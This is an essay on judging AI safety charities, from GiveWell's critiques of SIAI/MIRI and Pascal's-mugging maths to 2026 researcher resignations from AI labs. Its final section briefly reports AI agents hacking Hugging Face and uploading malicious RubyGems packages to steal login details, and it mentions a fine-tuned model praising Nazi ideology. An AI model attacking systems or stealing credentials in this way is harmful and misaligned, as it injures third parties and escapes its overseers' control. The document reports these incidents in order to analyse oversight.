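Amodei worked out the mathematics for GiveWell, assuming that the donor's earlier beliefs and the errors in the estimate both follow a bell curve. If a typical action has a value of 0 and the values have a standard deviation of 1, an action estimated at *X* with a standard error of *σ* has an adjusted value of *X*/(1 + *σ*²).

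| Estimated value | Standard error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0.001 |

The mugger's claim is as unreliable as it is large, so the more people he threatens to kill, the less attention he deserves.

This depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes enormously valuable actions almost impossible from the start. A donor who thinks the best charities are hundreds of times better than ordinary ones could apply the method to logarithms, as GiveWell allows. She might believe that a good charity saves a life for about $10,000, give or take a factor of 10, and suspect that the Minicamp's figure of $48 could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Her new best guess should then be about $5,900, or about $690 if the $48 were reliable to within a factor of 10.

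The unreliable estimate therefore changes her mind a little, but much less than it would if she took it literally. This version is more realistic but gives less protection against muggers, because a larger claim with the same reliability does raise her final estimate. Philosophers still disagree about the general problem. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, considers how far it helps to allow for mistakes in one's own expected value calculations.

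SIAI and GiveWell agreed that nobody should defend SIAI's project by arguing that it is worthwhile even at an infinitesimal probability of success. When Karnofsky interviewed SIAI in February 2011, he said that some people had made this argument to him, and he rejected it as a Pascal's Mugging. SIAI's representatives said that others might use the argument on their behalf, but that they didn't. Yudkowsky later wrote on Less Wrong that people working on existential risk shouldn't argue from tiny probabilities, because some of the available work has at least a moderate chance of succeeding.

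According to *Pascal's mugging*, a reference entry on the subject, some people also wrongly apply the term to anything with high stakes, even if the probability isn't small. The entry compares work on existential risks to voting. One vote has very little chance of deciding an election, but that doesn't make campaigning a fraud. Similarly, in the Minicamp model one dollar would lower the risk by only three in a billion, but $10 million would lower it by three percentage points. A donor should therefore ask whether the whole programme would have a reasonable chance of working if it were fully funded, and Karnofsky doubted that SIAI's would.

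### Was it too early?

Research can also come too soon to be useful. In a May 2011 conversation with Karnofsky, Tallinn compared work on AI safety to defusing a bomb. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, said that there might not be a bomb, or that it might look very different from what people expected, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky thought there was a bomb, but that none of them knew anything about bombs and that a bomb squad might or might not be on its way. He argued that people who understand so little should work on other important problems.

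Tallinn answered that even if 2011 wasn't the ideal time to build safety tools, doing nothing would be much worse. He gave AGI at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years, which Karnofsky didn't find unreasonable. But Karnofsky expected people to build many powerful specialised AIs before an AGI, and thought one of these, such as a "philosopher AI", might quickly reproduce everything SIAI had done and go far beyond it. Tallinn replied that SIAI shouldn't count on this without a plausible account of who would build such a system, and that the developers of specialised AI he had met were mostly unaware of the problem.

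Amodei's doubts have held up well. He suggested that a company such as Google or Facebook might discover something that changed people's ideas about intelligent systems. Tallinn thought this unlikely, except possibly at Google. Today's language models use a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017, and SIAI's work on decision theory has little relevance to them.

Karnofsky's prediction came true in a form he didn't expect. AI systems can now do advanced mathematics and could probably redo much of SIAI's early technical work quickly. But they are general-purpose models, not specialised ones, and they are the same systems that people are trying to make safe. Anyone who waited for these tools before studying the danger would have started after companies were already using them.

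The early work that lasted mostly described problems. Weld and Etzioni, for example, raised concerns about side effects, and Omohundro about shutdown. Neither gave later researchers a solution, and some of them might have noticed the problems anyway when their systems misbehaved. The early work probably helped mainly by getting them to look for these problems sooner.

It also brought people such as Tallinn into the field, and both sceptics on the call went on to work on AI safety. But if SIAI brought AGI closer by helping DeepMind find an investor, the harm could outweigh everything else it achieved in those years.

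### The next dollar in a larger field

An extra dollar probably does less good now than it did in the field's early years, because the field is so much larger. On the simple assumption that each doubling of total spending reduces the risk by the same amount, an extra dollar does half as much good each time spending doubles. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit about 570 times as much in 2026 as all groups working on AI safety spent in 2014. On this assumption, a dollar in 2014 did as much good as $570 does today, provided that it paid for equally relevant work. Even if only one early project in a hundred was relevant, an early dollar did more good than five dollars do today.

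This supports Tallinn more than the record of early research would suggest. But the assumption could easily be wrong. Some experiments need expensive computers and a working model to study, and money could not have provided the model in 2011. Researchers can now test a remedy on the kind of system that companies use, so their work is more likely to be relevant, though it is also less neglected.

The average result of past spending is also a poor guide to what more money will buy. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* includes an argument about this between a reader and someone who helps run a training programme for researchers. The reader pointed out that the last person a programme admits will usually be the weakest. The organiser agreed in principle but thought the effect was small, because staff had often misjudged who would do good work, and because an extra trainee sometimes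 let them support another mentor, who might look for different qualities in applicants.

Some areas of the field are also much more neglected than others. For example, far more conference papers cover interpretability than cover controlling a model that is trying to do harm. Staff time is now scarcer than money, so an experienced researcher who moves into a neglected area may add far more than another donor with $100,000, the amount that was supposed to buy one good paper in 2011.

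## How GiveWell judged the Singularity Institute, and how such organisations are judged now

A donor who accepts that unfriendly AI is a serious risk, and that more work could reduce it, still has to decide whom to fund. GiveWell's evaluation of SIAI is the best-documented attempt to do so. Karnofsky published his reasons at each stage and later explained which ones he had come to think were wrong.

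### "Hold" or "sell"

Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks but that the Singularity Institute wasn't a strong opportunity for donors. At the time, he knew the subject only from two blogs and from talking to Michael Vassar, the institute's president. He said in the comments that the arguments he had heard for existential risk charities would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the people carrying it out. He thought projects with visible results in the short or medium term were more likely to succeed, because the people running them get a chance to notice their mistakes. He would have supported a lot of spending on anything that cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1 per cent, but he knew of no project that he believed would do so.

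Nick Beckstead, who later worked for Karnofsky, replied that people can be sure a probability is above some low level without knowing what it is. Beckstead couldn't say how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he put the chance at one in a thousand or more. Karnofsky answered that he couldn't comfortably put SIAI's chance of success above any level, which is hard to defend if he meant it literally. But Beckstead's method works better for a danger than for a charity because, as another commenter pointed out, a charity can make things worse, so a small chance of success isn't enough to show that a donation does more good than harm.

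In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others from SIAI. The institute wasn't asking GiveWell for new donors, so he asked whether it was a "hold", which existing donors should go on supporting, or a "sell", which they should drop. In that interview and in a long critique on Less Wrong in May 2012, he judged SIAI by five main criteria:

- achievements that outsiders can recognise, such as patents, commercial products and relevant publications
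- endorsements from informed people who agree with the institute's specific arguments
- a workable approach to the problem
- a use for more money
- sound management.

### What SIAI could show

Karnofsky told SIAI that his opinion depended on whether its people had rare insight and unusually good judgement. He didn't think they needed patents to prevent a catastrophe, but he thought people with such abilities ought to be able to do something that many had tried and few had managed. He saw few achievements of that kind, and SIAI's publications were in philosophy, which he thought might not be relevant.

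SIAI answered that it had often changed direction. For example, Yudkowsky had been creating a programming language called Flare, which might have impressed people, but he decided it solved the wrong problem. Staff were trying to publish papers in academic journals and preparing work for an AGI conference at Google. The institute was less sure about patents and products, because knowledge that helped people build AGI could lead to an unfriendly one. Karnofsky suggested the institute could work in harmless areas, such as speech recognition and translation.

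Translation turned out to be a poor example, because Google's researchers first tested the network design behind today's language models on it. SIAI therefore had a reason to be careful even with translation. Its caution was a fair excuse for having no products, but donors still had no evidence of its ability.

The institute named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as its most impressive supporters. By 2012, Karnofsky had heard about Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil many times but hadn't seen either publicly agree with the institute's specific views, and their talks at the Singularity Summit made him think they disagreed. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky was right to discount such support, since a rich donor may like a charity's conference without believing its main argument. Muehlhauser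 replied that the institute hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements, and that the leading AI textbook now had several pages on the risk and discussed Yudkowsky's work.

Karnofsky was harsher about the institute's belief in its own superior rationality. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and agreed with nearly everything in them, but he compared them to enjoyable essays on what makes a good basketball player, which don't show that their author can play. He also thought the institute's belief in its superior rationality did harm, because SIAI's people tended to blame disagreement on others' poor reasoning instead of improving their own arguments. Muehlhauser conceded that he and others at SIAI had often overestimated their own rationality.

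Karnofsky also thought SIAI should have considered tools that give people advice instead of agents that act. He saw a more than 90 per cent chance that its idea of "Friendly" and "unfriendly" goals would prove irrelevant, unimportant or meaningless. One reason was that programmers often can't separate a system's intelligence from its usefulness. As far as he knew, IBM's programmers could judge the intelligence of their quiz program Watson only by comparing its answers with those of a well-informed person. He therefore thought a successful AI might have good behaviour built in.

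That was partly right, since companies do train chatbots to be helpful. But the version of GPT-4o that praised Nazi ideology after fine-tuning could still write code, which suggests a model can behave badly without losing its abilities.

### What SIAI changed

Muehlhauser read a draft of the critique and wrote that he generally considered its complaints either correct, especially those about past organisational competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this response in SIAI's favour and put it at the top of the post.

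Some of Karnofsky's criticisms were about basic management. He hadn't seen a satisfactory public account of the 2009 theft, which he blamed on poor hiring or weak controls. He also complained that staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts and rationality training instead of AI. Muehlhauser said this was deliberate, because a serious research team needed a few million dollars a year and a larger pool of interested people to recruit from.

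By then SIAI had consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people checked them regularly. It had published a strategic plan and begun monthly progress reports. When Muehlhauser took over and phoned the institute's advisers, most said the institute had never asked for their advice. Rationality training moved to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and from 2013 the institute concentrated on technical research.

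Muehlhauser argued that SIAI couldn't have made these improvements without more money than it had in earlier years. A reader pointed out that many of them cost very little. Yudkowsky gave a more convincing explanation, that the funding had kept the institute going until it could hire Muehlhauser. This is a reason to be glad earlier donors gave, but a risky reason to support another badly run charity, because most of them don't find someone like him.

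Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money into a fund and wait for better organisations. He didn't think a group deserved support just because it was the only one working on an important problem. Muehlhauser replied that reforming SIAI would be easier than starting again. He accepted that if somebody created a more effective and equally flexible group, SIAI should probably close and try to pass its donors on to it.

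One reader asked Karnofsky how likely it was that an organisation meeting his standards would appear within five or ten years if SIAI's donors waited. Institutes with much more academic standing than SIAI appeared at Cambridge and Berkeley within about five years. A donor who waited would have had better options but would have missed the years when money was scarcest.

### Could SIAI's own claims do harm?

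Sinick feared that SIAI could increase the danger even if its arguments were right. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), he described clever people he had met as a graduate student in mathematics. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky didn't find him credible, and Sinick believed this made them less willing to think about existential risk at all.

Sinick's main example was Yudkowsky's remark that, if a meteorite hit him, Vassar would take over "responsibility for seeing the planet through to safety". Readers could easily take this to mean that Yudkowsky's work was worth more than almost anybody else's, and they had no way to check it. Sinick advised donors to withhold their money until SIAI required its staff to be more careful about such claims.

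Carl Shulman, who worked with SIAI, accepted that the institute had done some damage of this kind but thought it had increased people's interest in existential risk overall. Vassar, as Sinick understood him, thought that people put off by such remarks were too irrational to be worth recruiting. That is a bad answer, because a busy outsider can't read everything and has good reason to be wary of people who make enormous claims about themselves.

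Another reader asked what Yudkowsky should say if a donor asked him directly whether SIAI's work was worth more than everyone else's. If he believed it was, he could hardly deny it. Sinick replied that an organisation doesn't have to volunteer everything it believes. He also thought Yudkowsky was wrong about the value of the work and far too confident, so more tact wouldn't have resolved his objection.

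Sinick had some trouble following his own advice. The following month, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, he admitted that he had damaged his credibility with some of the people he wanted to influence. In 2014 he added that his concerns had been legitimate but less important than he had thought.

Better evidence came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy reviewed the institute under its new name, MIRI. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. So Sinick was probably right that the harm was real. But Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with an important part in publicising the problem, so Shulman may have been right about the overall effect.

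### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Like XiXiDu, Karnofsky had long asked why so few experts seemed worried. He had assumed that they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to explain. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he no longer believed this. He now thought that no established field had the relevant expertise, because the risk combined technical and social questions and didn't belong naturally to any branch of computer science.

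His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, describes how this happened. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risk, or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have specific reasons to dismiss it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it received a great deal of praise, and Stuart Russell publicly agreed that giving an AI the right values was a real problem. The critics' arguments didn't persuade Karnofsky, and none of the AI researchers he came across used his own argument about tools. Reports from a conference in early 2015 convinced him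 that the hidden counterarguments didn't exist.

The reception of *Superintelligence* also supports Sinick's point about presentation, because much the same message was better received when an Oxford professor set it out carefully. But excitement about deep learning had grown in the meantime, which may partly explain the difference.

Karnofsky also learned more about the technology. Reinforcement learning made agents look easier to build than tools, and he found it harder than expected to understand how deep learning systems reached their answers. He also became less strict about requiring quick feedback. Reading history, he found more people than he had expected who had been right about important things mainly by reasoning, such as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued for equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery. But Karnofsky still preferred projects that could test their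 work, and thought it unwise to act on an argument just because it seemed logical.

He doubted that stubbornness or a simple logical error had held him back, and said he had needed new evidence to change his mind. That seems fair about *Superintelligence* and the conference, but he could have found out earlier whether AI researchers had studied the question. Before 2012 he had discussed tools and agents with friends in technical fields, who often found his idea intuitive, but their agreement didn't show that anyone had examined the risk closely.

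His reasons mostly concern the importance of the problem. He credited MIRI with running itself better, but he didn't say that he found its research convincing.

### Paying MIRI while doubting its research

That year Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. MIRI (2016) called this its largest grant to date. The decision followed an unusually thorough review, for which MIRI chose five of its best recent papers and results. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, reviewed four of the papers, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student. An Open Philanthropy staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research mattered.

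Most of the work concerned how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that take too long to check. For instance, someone who hasn't calculated the billionth digit of pi might reasonably give each possible digit a one in ten chance. A good theory would explain how such estimates should change as the reasoner does more mathematics.

The reviewers generally found the papers difficult but unimpressive, although one thought few computer scientists could have written the paper he or she read. Together, the five results seemed comparable to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI through deep learning within 20 years.

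MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. It may have been right, since unfamiliar research takes a long time to understand, and Christiano, who had thought about these subjects longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. But if a poor review is likely either way, donors learn little from one and need another way to judge the work.

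Open Philanthropy had several other reasons to fund MIRI. It thought its own judgement might be wrong, and it wanted more researchers and more variety of thought in a very small field. It also knew that the institute had written publicly and in detail about the problem of an AI's values as early as 2001, when very few others were considering it. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this early work.

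Rewarding past work is odd for a donor interested in marginal value, because the money can't affect what has already been done. But Open Philanthropy also argued that MIRI had done good in unpredictable ways before and might do so again. Still, the first organisation to see a problem may not be the best at solving it.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant covered three years and gave MIRI 2.5 times as much a year as before. The main reason for the increase was a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction" from an outstanding machine learning researcher. This was the one result that outsiders hadn't reviewed in 2016, because MIRI hadn't yet written it up. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research, given the opinions of most of its advisers, but it now saw a stronger case that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin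 Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists another grant to MIRI of $2,652,500 over two years.

By Karnofsky's five criteria, the institute had improved most where the problem was ordinary management:

| Criterion | 2011 and 2012 | 2016 and 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable achievements | Few, and its papers were in philosophy | One impressive paper and a praised result on logical induction |
| Informed endorsements | Donors, but few experts | One outstanding machine learning researcher |
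| Workable approach | Probably irrelevant, in Karnofsky's view | Unlikely to help with deep learning, in the advisers' view |
| Use for more money | No immediate plans | Four to six more researchers for $1.5 million a year |
| Sound management | A large theft and weak controls | Better operations and a clearer focus |

The doubts about the approach have held up well. Today's most capable systems came from deep learning, and MIRI later lost confidence in its main research programme. SIAI was right that the problem deserved far more attention than it was getting. Its donors helped bring the problem that attention, but the research meant to solve it achieved much less.

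### Inside the companies or outside them

In 2016 Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI had very little practical experience with machine learning. It guessed that safety researchers would probably do more good at places such as the top AI companies, where they could study the most advanced systems. Ten years later, some of the people best placed to do that work are leaving those companies.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but believed they must reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

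His evidence is more about incentives than misconduct. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and hadn't seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew. He also left before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain financially from making its technology sound powerful. This makes him a more believable witness but doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

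People had resigned with similar warnings before. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research, suggested in February 2026 that it had been hard to make sure the organisation's principles really guided its actions. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time was different because important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed with the warning.

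One was Evan Hubinger, who wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". So at least some company researchers can criticise their employer openly, though many others apparently prefer to do it privately. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that staff at several companies discussed Coxon's posts in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and that some urged executives to pause.

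Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent evaluator, about two weeks before Coxon's announcement was widely reported. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. He pointed to an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe, which he attributed partly to luck.

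Benton wants companies to disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement, report accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors confirm that they meet minimum standards. He fears that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing (Rai, 2026, *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*). Support for this fear emerged on the day he published, when researchers disclosed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public collection of software, about four months earlier, in May. The agents had uploaded hundreds of malicious packages and tried to steal users' login details.

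Outside evaluators have a serious weakness of their own, since they can see only what the companies show them. Even METR, which had far more access to Anthropic than SIAI ever had to a leading developer, couldn't publish most of its best evidence. An independent body can criticise a company, but it may lose its access if the company dislikes the criticism. Benton's proposal would work much better if the law required companies to give assessors access.

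The companies haven't denied that there is a problem. Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026). Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Amodei then published a long essay calling for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him.

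A company gives up little by offering to slow down if its rivals do the same, but it could give up a lot by slowing down alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public within a year, and both worry about Chinese competitors. The Irish Times also reports that they fear an agreement among themselves to pause could break competition law. Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) notes a suspicion that the companies want to shape how governments control AI. That may be true, but it wouldn't show that their warnings are false.

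In an open letter in October to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged those who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He had himself played down colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to go on doing work he loved, and he told himself that other people would fix any catastrophic risks in time. After ChatGPT was released, he could no longer believe this.

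This is a good warning about how a well-paid researcher might deceive herself, but it applies more strongly to some jobs than others. A company may slow down a little when someone who makes its models more capable resigns, but it may just test its models less well when the person who leaves was testing them for dangerous behaviour. Benton avoided part of this problem by taking what he knew to an evaluator. But if every safety researcher did the same, evaluators would have fewer people inside the companies who understood their questions and wanted to answer them.

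Donors have an easier choice than researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI can pay for their own safety teams, so a donation will usually add more at an independent body. Karnofsky's criteria still work for judging these bodies, and access to leading models is an important part of a workable approach. A donor could ask what an evaluator has found that the AI company hadn't already disclosed, and whether the evaluator can publish its findings without the company's permission.

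A researcher who can delay the release of a dangerous model may do more good by staying, but if managers routinely ignore her warnings, Bengio's advice is probably right. He can't easily tell from outside which position his former students are in.
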